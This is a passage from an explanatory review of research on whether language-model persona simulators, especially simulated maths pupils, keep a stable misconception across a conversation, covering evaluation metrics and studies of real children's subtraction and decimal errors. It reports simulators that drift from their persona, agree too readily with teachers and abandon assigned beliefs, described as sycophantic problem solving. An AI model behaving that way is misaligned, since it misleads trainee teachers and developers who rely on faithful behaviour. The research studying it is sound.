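# Testing whether AI-simulated people keep stable beliefs over a conversation

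## Persona simulators and where a state could be kept

A persona simulator is a language model prompted or trained to speak as a particular person or type of person. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The same program can reply as a helpful assistant, an annoyed customer or a child who struggles with arithmetic, depending on the text it starts from. Education researchers work mostly with simulated learners, which are persona simulators that play students with limited knowledge. The developer usually supplies a knowledge profile, a written description of what the student knows, does not know and gets wrong.

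A student's errors often come from a misconception, a wrong idea or procedure that produces predictable errors, unlike a slip, which a student may make once and never again. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Given 182 - 125, this student works out 5 - 2 = 3 and 8 - 2 = 6, and answers 63 instead of 57. The same procedure gives 134 for 264 - 138 instead of 126. A teacher who has spotted the procedure can predict both wrong answers, and can also predict that the student will get 187 - 125 right, since no column there needs borrowing.

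A child with this habit carries it to the next problem. It is unclear whether a simulator does, because the model playing the child can subtract correctly. It might answer 63 once, as the profile specifies, and then solve the next problem correctly. A test therefore needs to establish whether the simulator has an internal state, meaning anything that carries the persona's beliefs from one turn to the next and shapes its later behaviour. Even a line in a text file would count if the replies depended on it.

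### What people use the simulators for

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that let trainee and working teachers practise drawing out a child's thinking. One of the pupils, Raphael, uses the smaller-from-larger procedure, and conversations with him averaged about 38 turns. If Raphael starts borrowing correctly halfway through, the teacher has nothing left to discover. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a worse outcome, which they call a "pedagogical placebo": the simulated student masters a difficult concept after one simple hint, and the novice teacher learns to rely on hints. They have no experiment showing that teachers pick up bad habits this way, but the worry seems reasonable.

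Developers also test AI tutors on simulated learners, but an unreliable pupil makes the results hard to interpret. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) told tutoring models either the pupil's actual misconception or a deliberately wrong one of the same broad type. After tutoring, the simulated pupil solved a new problem in 76.6% of dialogues where the tutor had the right diagnosis and in 80.8% where it had the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the pupil may recover whatever the tutor talks about, in which case no tutor could have shown the benefit of a good diagnosis. Lee and colleagues argue against the second explanation by pointing out that the pupil solved only 6.6% of the problems without tutoring, and that recovery rates differed by 21 percentage points between profiles. These figures show that the pupil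 starts out ignorant and that some profiles are harder to correct than others, but they don't show that the pupil responds to whether the tutor has addressed the right misconception, as the experiment required.

The simulator's quality matters more when it helps to train the tutor. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a chess tutor by reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations after which a simulated student chose a better move. Competitive players then checked the tutors' explanations for misleading factual errors. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was prompted to play the student, 71.6% of the explanations were free of such errors, slightly worse than the 75.7% for a tutor with no reinforcement learning. With the researchers' own trained simulator, the figure was 90.5%. But the reward used with that simulator had two extra parts, one of which penalised misdescriptions of the board,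 so the improvement can't all be attributed to a steadier student.

Outside education, trainee clinicians practise on simulated patients, and simulated customers are used to test AI agents that have to follow company rules. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on such tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) records a simulated customer giving out a phone number before the agent has asked for it, so the task no longer tests whether the agent asks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators were more cooperative and pushed back less when something went wrong.

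These findings are about simulators that behave unlike people, which a simulator could do consistently. *BayesBench* (2026) is more relevant to unstable states because it describes a case of persona drift, the gradual departure from an assigned persona. Its simulated person, which fed evidence to another model turn by turn, grew more agreeable as the conversation lengthened and gradually lost its assigned stance, so the developers added firmer reminders after the third turn.

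Some uses don't need a state. A test developer estimating how many pupils will choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question needs only one realistic answer from each simulated pupil, with no memory. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of work on AI tutoring, warns that a simulator valid for one purpose may not be valid for another.

### How a turn comes about

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the mechanism. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

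P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ)

The system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. In a conversation, the sequence begins with a prompt that describes the persona, followed by the teacher's first message, the pupil's first reply and so on. The model generates each new reply from the prompt and the whole transcript so far.

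The software around the model makes this visible. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the programmer sends the full conversation again with every request. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a short time, but it is still the same conversation. The programmer may also write some of the model's earlier replies by hand. A researcher can therefore insert a line in which the pupil answers 63, and the model will continue from it even though it never produced that answer.

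Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who settles the role while playing it. A human actor playing a pupil can also decide on a character beforehand and remember the decision. The model's prompt gives only a brief sketch, which the conversation can extend or overwrite. This suggests one way a misconception could fade. After twenty turns about borrowing, the few lines of the profile are a small part of the text that the next reply has to fit.

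### Five places to keep a belief

The most obvious place to keep the pupil's belief is the prompt. The model receives the prompt at every turn, so this works well for a belief that should last but badly for one that should change. For example, an instruction to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger stays in the prompt even after the teacher has explained borrowing, unless the developer's software rewrites it.

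The transcript does change. Once the pupil has said "5 take away 2 is 3", that sentence is part of the input to every later reply, and so is the teacher's explanation of why it is wrong. Lapses also stay in the transcript, so if the pupil borrows correctly by mistake at turn five, later replies have that correct borrowing as input. The prompt and transcript can also contradict each other, and nothing in the mechanism determines which should take precedence.

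Systems also differ in what the transcript includes. Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and a simulator could use it to note what the pupil believes. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its newer models keep this reasoning from earlier turns by default, while for older ones the software removes it. A system may also summarise very long conversations automatically, and the summary could well omit the detail that the pupil never borrows. A choice that appears nowhere in the text, such as the secret object in a guessing game, has no obvious place to be stored between turns.

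While a model processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These could hold a compact representation of what the pupil thinks, and researchers have ways to look for one. But the activations are determined by the text and the model's weights, so they don't give the simulator a separate memory. Software may store them between turns to save computing time, though it could also recalculate them.

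A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can hold a good deal about a particular student. Yang and colleagues first trained a small add-on to a model on 100,000 records from 100 chess players, then made a separate copy for each of 30 other players and trained it further on 1,000 of that player's records. Each copy tends to make its player's habitual mistakes without any description in the prompt. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so they can give a simulated student a steady starting point, but what the student learns during use has to be stored somewhere else.

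The remaining option is an external record, which software keeps outside the model and consults before each reply. *KnowSim* (2026), which tests AI assistants on simulated users who learn, records whether the user knows each item of a topic well, partly understands it, struggles with it or doesn't know it. A novice starts with half of the items unknown. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has a model infer the student's condition from the dialogue before each reply, including whether a misconception is active, destabilised or resolved. An external record is easy to inspect and update, but it helps only if the reply is consistent with it. Some developers enforce this. Yuan and colleagues describe a virtual classroom called MATHVC, in which a controller filters or regenerates a reply that mentions something the character isn't supposed to know.

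### Assigned, stated and driving states

Suppose that, in his profile, Raphael always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one. That is his assigned state. If the teacher asks how he subtracts and he answers "I take the little number from the big one", that is his stated belief. Neither guarantees that he will answer 134 when the teacher sets 264 - 138. His answer depends on what drives the model's behaviour at that moment, which could be the profile, the pattern of earlier answers or the model's own knowledge of arithmetic.

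*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found gaps of this kind in the Trust Game, an economic experiment that measures how far players trust each other and return that trust. Neither the beliefs that models stated about how their characters would act nor the beliefs that researchers imposed reliably matched what the characters then did. Asking a persona what it thinks is therefore a weak test on its own. A correct answer to a new problem is better evidence, though still indirect. *AgentSchool* (2026) simulates a school in which each pupil has an explicit learner record, and by design it treats a pupil's performance as evidence about the pupil's state, separate from the state itself.

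### Four turns with the subtracting pupil

A short lesson shows what a stable state would look like from outside. The teacher sets 182 - 125, and the pupil answers 63 and explains the column method. In the second turn, the teacher praises the neat handwriting and sets 264 - 138. Nobody has questioned the method, so the pupil should use it again and answer 134. This is persistence, which means keeping a belief across turns when nothing relevant has challenged it.

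In the third turn the teacher correctly says that 134 is wrong, but tells the pupil to line up the columns more carefully, which misses the cause because the columns were already lined up. Do and colleagues list several reactions that would fit a pupil with this misconception. The pupil might defend the method, stick to the answer without much thought or become confused. The pupil should not flip, which means changing from the persona's wrong answer to the correct one. If the pupil now answers 126, the most likely explanation is re-solving, where the model drops the simulated belief and works out the answer from its own knowledge. Do and colleagues found that prompted models did this often.

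In the fourth turn the teacher finally addresses the ones column. The pupil can't take 8 from 4, so one of the six tens can become ten ones. Then 14 - 8 = 6 and 5 - 3 = 2, and the pupil gets 126. Selective revision means changing a belief only when feedback addresses its cause, rather than after any correction.

A simulated pupil can easily have one of these properties without the other. A pupil prompted never to change an answer would behave perfectly for three turns and fail the fourth. An ordinary helpful assistant would probably fail the third turn, though it would pass the fourth. Even a pupil who passes all four may not have learned anything lasting, so a fifth problem would be needed to test whether the new method has replaced the old one.

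### The competence paradox and the levels E0 to E4

Yuan and colleagues use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. Unlike a child who can't borrow in subtraction, the model has the procedure and, they argue, cannot "unknow" it, so expert knowledge keeps influencing its replies even when the prompt asks for a novice. Xu and colleagues call the visible result "competence leakage", meaning that a simulated learner shows knowledge or self-awareness that its profile rules out.

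The argument is plausible, but knowing the answer does not in itself make the role impossible. Teachers know how to subtract and can still play a convincing pupil who doesn't, and Yuan and colleagues themselves mention human experts who feign ignorance so that a student will explain things to them. Success depends on whether something keeps the replies consistent with the profile. Experiments can test this, but *Towards Valid Student Simulation* is a theoretical work and reports none.

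It does set out three requirements that such experiments should check. Fidelity of error means that the simulator applies the misconception consistently wherever it is relevant, so that 264 - 138 gives 134 and 325 - 74 gives 351. Epistemic consistency means that mistakes and explanations both follow from the stated limits of the pupil's knowledge, and stay stable across similar problems and over many turns. A simulated pupil who gives the answer 63, which is right for the role, but explains it as a slip in borrowing fails this requirement. Boundary of competence concerns everything outside the misconception. The pupil should get 187 - 125 right and should not make random errors or use expert shortcuts. Raphael's profile, for instance, rules out checking a subtraction by adding.

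Yuan and colleagues also want developers to declare what kind of state a simulated learner is supposed to have, and they define five levels for this.

| Level | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing about knowledge, sources of error or change |
| E1, static bounded | A fixed set of skills, gaps or error templates that stays the same during the interaction |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | Knowledge or error patterns that change with an outside signal, such as a mastery score, but no explicit model of misconceptions |
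| E3, misconception-structured | An explicit, stable model of misconceptions or partial procedures that causes the errors |
| E4, calibrated or learned | A state, and rules for how it changes, fitted to data from real learners |

The subtracting pupil could be simulated at E1 with a fixed prompt saying that the pupil cannot do subtraction with borrowing. Such a pupil should get 264 - 138 wrong, but the profile gives no reason to expect 134 over any other wrong answer. At E3 the developer writes down the pupil's procedure, so 134 becomes a prediction that a test can refute. The prompts that Do and colleagues used specify less than either version, since they give the model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it.

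The levels are less consistent about whether a state should change. On the reporting card that Yuan and colleagues attach, a system may claim a level only if it also meets the criteria of the levels below it, from E1 up. But E1 requires a state that does not change and E2 requires one that the system updates, so no system can literally satisfy both. This matters in practice for a simulated pupil like Raphael. His profile spells out the procedure in full, which fits E3, but his designers do not want him to learn. He may follow the teacher's directions on one problem, but he is supposed to go back to his old method on the next. If he answered 126 in the fourth turn and made another smaller-from-larger error in the fifth, that would be correct behaviour, but in a simulated pupil meant to learn from a good explanation, the same two answers would look like a state that failed to last.

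## What scores on single answers measure and miss

The four-turn lesson with the subtracting pupil takes some work to set up, because someone has to write the feedback and decide what a good reaction would be. Scoring one reply at a time takes much less work, and many evaluations of simulated learners do only that.

### The usual scores

Accuracy is the simplest score, and it can reveal a bad simulator. Researchers give simulated pupils the same test as real ones and compare the share of right answers. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) did this with a reading test for ten- and eleven-year-olds in Norway. The children got 68.7% right on average, while models told to answer as a typical child were close to perfect. Random guessing matched the children's spread of scores better than any of the leading models did, and more capable models matched it worse.

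A matching error rate is weaker evidence, since the simulator may miss questions that a real student would get right. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) simulated students on algebra questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. Its method decides whether an answer will be right by sampling from a map of the student's skills. One rival method had the same error rate and scored almost the same on two of the metrics. The methods differed clearly only on a metric for where the errors fell. In subtraction, a pupil who can't borrow should get 264 - 138 wrong and 187 - 125 right, but a simulator that did the reverse would have the same accuracy.

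Another score measures whether the simulator reproduces a real pupil's wrong answer. If the pupil wrote 63, the simulator gets a point for writing 63. Researchers who have transcripts can also hide a student's next message, have the simulator write one, and measure how similar the two are in wording or meaning. Or they can ask a teacher whether the reply sounds like a child wrote it. An LLM judge, which is a language model that labels or scores another model's replies, can do this for less money.

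### Two simulators that both answer 63

Suppose a teacher sets 182 - 125 for two simulated pupils, and both write "63". The first pupil's profile spells out the smaller-from-larger procedure, while the second pupil's prompt says only that the answer to give for this problem is 63. All of these scores give the two replies the same mark, because the replies are identical. When the teacher sets 264 - 138, the first pupil should answer 134. The second will probably answer 126, since its prompt contains nothing about the new problem and the model can subtract correctly.

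Asking for the working helps, but only up to a point. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates different lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer. The answer 63 can also come from a pupil who misreads 182 as 188 and then subtracts correctly. That pupil made a slip and should get the next problem right. An explanation would distinguish the slip from the misconception, but a model that already has the number 63 can make up an explanation to fit it, so the teacher still needs another problem.

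### Predicting what a real student wrote next

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a much more detailed set of scores. They used about 1,900 online chats from Eedi, a learning platform, in which trained tutors helped middle-school pupils in the UK with a multiple-choice maths question. They kept 382 chats for testing. At each student turn, a model received the question and the real conversation up to that point, and wrote the student's next message. They scored each message from 0 to 1 on seven metrics.

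Some of the simulators were large models that received only a prompt. The simplest version ("zero-shot") gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a few guidelines on behaving like a student. Other versions added a personality description, an example dialogue or an "oracle" summary, which described how the student behaved in the same dialogue the model had to simulate. The researchers also trained two small Llama models on the real students' messages, then trained them further toward replies that scored well on the metrics.

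| Metric | What it measures | GPT-4.1, zero-shot | GPT-4.1, oracle | Llama 8B, after both rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Same type of move as the real student, such as answering or asking | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Correctness | Both replies right, or both wrong | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Errors | Same error, where the real student was wrong | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge acquisition | Similar estimated change in the student's skills | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
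| Cosine similarity | Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared wording | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Tutor response | How probable the tutor's actual next message becomes | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A simulator that always answers correctly can get a substantial score for correctness but zero for errors, which is why the zero-shot scores for the two can look contradictory. Correctness covers only turns where the tutor asked something with a right answer, and the real students were right more often than wrong. If a student was right on 60 of 100 such turns, this simulator would score 0.60 for correctness without simulating the student at all. Its error score would be zero because it would make no errors to match the student's on the other 40 turns. GPT-4.1 came close to this because it mostly answered correctly.

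In one published example, a pupil had to find the missing number in 5/8 × ? = 1/6 and suggested "5/8 divided by 1/6", which is the wrong way round. Every prompted version of GPT-4.1 divided the right way round, including the one with the oracle summary. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model that was also given the scoring criteria, went on to solve the whole problem, getting 4/15. Only the 8B Llama model with both rounds of training made the pupil's mistake.

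The 0.02 shows that GPT-4.1 doesn't make a particular child's errors by default. It doesn't show that the model drops a misconception it has been given, because the zero-shot prompt didn't include one. The prompt said that the student "may or may not know how to solve it already" and would take a test at the end. A perfect score would be impossible anyway, since the same child might answer differently on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues say that the maximum must be below 1 and that nobody knows what it is.

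The oracle result is harder to explain, because the summary described the types of error the student made. When one student picked -5 as the largest of -5, -8, 7 and -6, for example, the summary described exactly that mistake. Yet the model matched only 19% of errors overall. Part of the gap may arise because the summary covers a whole dialogue in one paragraph, so the model has to work out which turn each error belongs to. But the model also saw the tutor's question, so a description of the error should have helped it more than it did.

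The trained models were better at sounding like pupils. Real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average. When a tutor asked one student if they were happy to enter their answer, the student typed "yes", whereas GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." The trained models avoided such polish, though the best of them went too far and averaged only 2.3 words. Without a summary, no trained model matched more than about 8% of the students' errors. A simulator can therefore improve a great deal on style while barely getting better at reproducing mistakes, and an average over all seven metrics would hide this.

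Three people who had taught or tutored maths checked 190 of the turns. Their labels for acts, correctness and errors agreed well with the automatic ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.61 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The oracle version again did best on errors, with 24%. So the metrics seem to measure what they should. But the error metric counts two wrong replies as the same error if they are mathematically equivalent. Two replies of 63 would match even if one came from the smaller-from-larger procedure and the other from a misread digit or a line in the prompt.

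### A metric for change

Knowledge acquisition is the one metric of the seven that looks at change. A separate model reads the dialogue and estimates, for each skill *k*, the probability *z* that the student has mastered it. The change at turn *i* is

Δᵢ,ₖ = *z*ᵢ,ₖ − *z*ᵢ₋₁,ₖ

The researchers compute this once with the real student's reply and once with the simulated reply. They sort the changes into five bins, numbered 0 to 4, so that each bin holds a fifth of the changes found in real dialogues. With *K* skills, the score is

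1 − (1/4*K*) Σₖ |bin(real Δᵢ,ₖ) − bin(simulated Δᵢ,ₖ)|

In one example, the tutor asks what 3/5 becomes with a denominator of 10. The student types "c", the letter of the right option, and the simulator writes "6/10". Both are right, so they would match perfectly if scored on correctness. But "c" could be a lucky guess, so the estimated gain is smaller for the student. The changes estimated from the student's reply fall in bins 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, while those from the simulator's reply all fall in bin 3. The differences add up to 8, so the score is 1 − 8/24 = 0.67.

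The estimates are rough, however. The model behind them predicts whether a student will get the next question right with an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The estimates also depend on how hard the next question is likely to be. The student who divided the fractions the wrong way round landed in the top bin for estimated gain because a tutor usually follows a mistake with an easier question, which the student then gets right. A high Δ therefore doesn't have to come from learning, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that Δ is linked to difficulty.

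For a stable state, the more serious limit is the history that the simulator receives, and this applies to all seven metrics. The model draws its reply from

M(*s* | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ, *q*, *P*)

where *q* is the question, *P* the prompt, *t* the tutor's messages and *s* the *real* student's earlier replies. Whatever the simulator wrote at earlier turns has gone. Suppose the real subtracting pupil answers 63, 134 and 351 to three problems in a row, and the simulator answers 126 to the second one. It loses the point for that turn, but for the third turn the software puts the child's 134 back into the transcript. The model now has two clear examples of the procedure to copy. A good score on the third turn would show that it can pick up a pattern from a child's record, which is useful, but not that it would have kept to the pattern by itself. Scarlatos and colleagues leave the realism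 of whole dialogues to future work.

### A misconception where it belongs and nowhere else

A stronger test is possible without any conversation. Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, trained models to have a misconception in algebra and set two conditions for success. The model must reproduce the misconception on the types of problem where it applies, and it must solve the other types correctly. The same five researchers used this test again in a later work, *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the formulas. For a misconception *M*,

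MA = average, over the problem types where *M* applies, of the share of answers that *M* predicts

CA_NA = average, over all other problem types, of the share of correct answers

Both have to reach 90%. One misconception is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(*x* + 2) becomes 3*x* + 2. A model with this misconception should make this mistake on equations with such brackets and solve the rest normally.

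These conditions measure two of Yuan and colleagues' requirements, fidelity of error and boundary of competence. The same test would work well for subtraction. It could include harder problems such as 523 - 147, which requires borrowing for both the ones and the tens, and which the pupil should answer with 424. The simulator that has only the number 63 in its prompt would almost certainly fail on these. A simulator that gets all subtraction wrong would fail on the problems without borrowing.

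When Liu and colleagues trained three small models on one misconception at a time, the models learned it but also got worse at unrelated problems. Judged only on whether they reproduced the known error, the models would have looked successful. Mixing correct examples into the training largely prevented this decline. When the models were trained on wrong final answers without the working, they reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. A wrong answer such as 63 seems to contain too little information about the procedure behind it for these models to learn that procedure.

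A model can have a high average score and still be inconsistent on one type of problem. If a misconception applies to five types, a model that shows it every time on four of them and half the time on the fifth still averages 90%, so a developer should also look at the results for each type.

This test gives stronger evidence of a general procedure than matching one wrong answer does, and it rules out both memorised answers and general incompetence. It can't show what happens to the procedure in a lesson, because the model doesn't have to carry anything from one problem to the next and no teacher objects to its answers. A model could pass and then switch to correct subtraction as soon as someone says "check that again", or keep the misconception even after an excellent explanation. Do and colleagues test for both possibilities by varying the feedback.

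### Scoring whole conversations

Moreau-Pernet (2026) criticizes Scarlatos and colleagues' method for stopping at single turns. In *EvalConvoLearn*, a simulated student talks to a simulated tutor for up to seven turns, so the student's own replies stay in the transcript. The framework compares many such conversations with real ones from Eedi on how often students solve the problem, how many questions they ask, how long their messages are, and what kinds of moves and errors they make.

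Moreau-Pernet tested two simulated learners built on GPT-4.1-mini. One kept written summaries of its past conversations, and the other kept a yes-or-no record of which skills it had mastered. Both solved around 90% of the problems, 56 percentage points more than the real students. The learner with the skill record made a more realistic mix of errors (on a scale where 0 means identical to the real mix, it scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.71), but this didn't make it any harder to teach. The trial was small, with three skills and eight conversations per skill in each of three runs, but a 56-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

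These students evidently recover too easily, which a score for one reply could not have shown. It would be harder to interpret a simulated class that solved problems as often as a real one, because the pupils who succeeded might be those whose misconception the tutor had addressed, or a random third of the class. The solution rate also depends on the tutor. When Moreau-Pernet removed the examples of real tutors' messages from the tutor's prompt, the tutor wrote longer messages and both learners moved further from the real students' results. A score from this framework therefore reflects both the pupil and the tutor, and Moreau-Pernet warns against comparing learners that had different tutors.

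### What teachers noticed

People can also judge a whole conversation. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (2025), Martynova, Macina and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders for MathDial, a collection of 2,861 dialogues. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, first wrote an incorrect solution and then played a student who believed it was correct.

Teachers in the MathDial project rated 79% of the dialogues as typical of a sixth-grader. The student's confusion cleared up in 83% of these dialogues but in only 43% of the others, which were also longer. The unsuccessful students may have behaved oddly, or teachers may have found them frustrating and marked them down. Either way, a simulator that re-solves the problem after the first hint could do well on this rating.

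In the interviews, some teachers noticed that the simulated student's knowledge jumped suddenly, or that the student agreed too readily. One said a human student would not "immediately abandon a solution they've come up with". Two thirds of the teachers felt that the student sometimes lost track of the earlier conversation, though just as many pointed out that real children also wander off the subject.

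Other simulated students had the opposite problem and repeated themselves. Of 377 written comments on the dialogues, 51 mentioned repetitive answers. In the interviews, teachers mostly considered it normal for a student to be stuck on one solution, and Martynova and colleagues recommend keeping this behaviour. The repetition could be persistence, but a model can also repeat an answer because it is already in the transcript. A teacher who reads "63" for the third time can't tell which it is without asking about a different problem.

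### When one answer is enough

None of this makes static scores useless. A test developer who wants to know how hard a new question is would normally have to try it on hundreds of pupils. The usual tool for analysing their answers is item response theory, which in its simplest form gives a student of ability β facing a question of difficulty δ the following chance of success:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − δ))

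If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The model treats a student's answers as independent once β is known, so it can't represent a belief that changes in response to one question and affects the answer to the next. Simulated students who answer each question without reference to earlier ones fit this assumption rather well.

Scores on single answers can also be good enough in practice. *SMART* (2025) trained simulated students to answer at a specified ability level and used their answers to estimate question difficulty. It beat earlier prediction methods on 49 short-answer reading questions and 50 Java programming tasks. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) took a similar approach to multiple-choice maths and recommends simulation as a cheap way to screen questions. It also found that models with weaker maths often simulated struggling students better, which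 makes sense if stronger models give correct answers even when simulating students who would get them wrong.

Single-answer scores can also measure how well a simulator matches a person at the start. Yang and colleagues test each of their simulated chess students on records of the same player held out of training. If the simulator doesn't reproduce that player's habitual mistakes on the first move, there is little point in testing whether it keeps making them over twenty moves.

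The difficulty estimates could still be wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) points out that one promising approach needed real students' answers to match the simulated abilities to real ones, and the developer was hoping to do without those answers. It also warns that making a model perform worse doesn't make it simulate a student faithfully. But the developer can check the difficulty estimates by trying a sample of the questions on real pupils and seeing whether the same ones are hard.

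## How real learners keep and revise misconceptions

Real pupils are also the obvious standard for how steady a simulated pupil should be. Researchers have catalogued children's subtraction mistakes since at least the 1920s. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton made this work much more exact. They described faulty procedures, which they called "bugs", precisely enough for a computer to run them, and compared the results with children's answers digit by digit.

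### How consistent the errors are

Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports Brown and Burton's results from a 15-problem subtraction test taken by 1,325 pupils. On more than 20% of the answer sheets, every answer matched what one faulty procedure would produce. On about another 20%, the answers fitted a single procedure closely but not perfectly. One group of 107 pupils got nine problems right and missed all six that required borrowing from a zero. They scored 60%, so they seemed to half understand subtraction, but they were missing one step.

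Consistent errors can look random to a teacher. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher saw no pattern in the mistakes for much of a school year. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, the pupil wrote down the digit to be carried and dropped the other one. For 2975 + 1828 this gives 3191 instead of 4803. The pupil did the same in multiplication, working out 8 × 6 = 48 and writing 4. Yet the pupil added 17 + 8 correctly, perhaps by counting on fingers, so even this very regular misconception didn't affect every sum where it could have applied.

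Many children don't fit such a description. Orey and Burton (1992) note in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have had misconceptions that nobody had catalogued, and others may have been guessing or changing their approach as they went.

### Errors that change during a test

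*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) offers an explanation for such changes. A pupil who lacks part of the correct procedure can get stuck partway through a problem, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. In 264 - 138, for example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow gets stuck at 4 - 8. A computer program would stop there, but a child improvises a repair. One repair is to swap the digits, which gives 8 - 4 = 4 and the answer 134. This is how the theory explains the smaller-from-larger procedure. Another is to write 0 in the column, which gives 130, and researchers have observed that procedure in real children too.

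How long a misconception lasts depends on how long the pupil remembers the repair. A pupil who stores it permanently will have the same misconception months later. One who remembers it only until the end of the test may have a different misconception two days later, and one who improvises a new repair each time will switch in the middle of a test. On this theory, the pupil's answers can change even though the gap in their knowledge stays the same, but only certain wrong answers are possible.

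In 1980 the evidence for switching was mostly anecdotal, but VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, prints a child's whole test that shows it. This child knew how to borrow but seemed unsure which column to take the ten from. VanLehn's explanation is that the textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost one. A problem such as 365 - 109 separates the two. The child dealt with problems like this in three ways:

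| What the child did | Answer it would give for 365 - 109 | Problems on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Took the ten from no column | 266 | 3 |
| Took it from the next column, which is correct | 256 | 2 |
| Took it from the leftmost column | 166 | 7 |

Nobody taught the child anything during the test. Someone who saw only the two correct solutions might conclude that the child had learned where to borrow from, but the child made the leftmost-column error on the next problems of this type. If a simulated pupil produced the same sequence, it could easily be mistaken for the model re-solving the problems and then returning to its role. The child would also fail the 90% threshold that Liu and colleagues set for models trained on a misconception, since the most common error accounts for only seven of the twelve problems.

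Other children were much steadier. Those who kept one misconception throughout a test often had it again two days later, and some still had it after six months. VanLehn gives the proportions for three school grades, starting with children aged about eight. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Grade | Errors due to stable misconceptions | No misconception | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
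| Third | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Fourth | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth | 13% | 60% | 27% |

Stable misconceptions became rarer as more children learned the correct method, but the proportion of children with neither a stable misconception nor the correct method hardly changed. This group presumably includes children who switched between errors and children whose errors had no recognisable pattern. A simulated class in which every struggling pupil always repeated their own error would therefore be unrealistic.

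Repair theory is better supported on switching than on the origin of misconceptions. It predicted that children would switch between repairs to the same impasse before there was evidence that they did. But its 1980 version could derive only 21 of the 89 faulty subtraction procedures that researchers had observed. Brown and VanLehn declined to add extensions that would have roughly doubled that number, because a theory that flexible could be made to fit almost anything.

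### Misconceptions over months and years

A test lasts less than an hour, so it can't show how long a misconception survives in ordinary schooling. The best evidence on that comes from how children compare decimals. Some think 0.125 is larger than 0.3 because it has more digits, while others pick 0.3 over 0.45, for instance because they think any number of tenths is larger than any number of hundredths. Stacey and Steinle (1999), in *Understanding decimals*, sorted the answers of 3,211 students into four categories, one of them expertise, and tracked how the students' categories changed. Over about a year, many students stayed in the same misconception category, but over longer periods they moved between categories.

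The two misconceptions also differed in how long they lasted. In *A longitudinal study of children's thinking about decimals*, Stacey and Steinle found that a small core of students held on to the idea that longer decimals are larger, whereas students seemed to drift in and out of the idea that shorter decimals are larger. *Grade-related trends in the prevalence and persistence of decimal misconceptions* (Steinle and Stacey, 2003), a later analysis of 9,862 tests, confirmed that some misconceptions persist more than others and that the pattern changes with age. Human learners probably have no single rate of persistence that a developer could copy.

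However, the categories are fairly coarse. About a quarter of students in Grades 7 to 10 chose the decimal with the fewest digits as the largest, and according to *Changes with Age in Students’ Misconceptions of Decimal Numbers*, several different ways of thinking lead to that choice. A student could switch between them and stay in the same category. Long gaps between tests can also hide changes, because a student who gives the same kind of answer a year later may have dropped the idea and picked it up again.

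### Coherent theories or fragments

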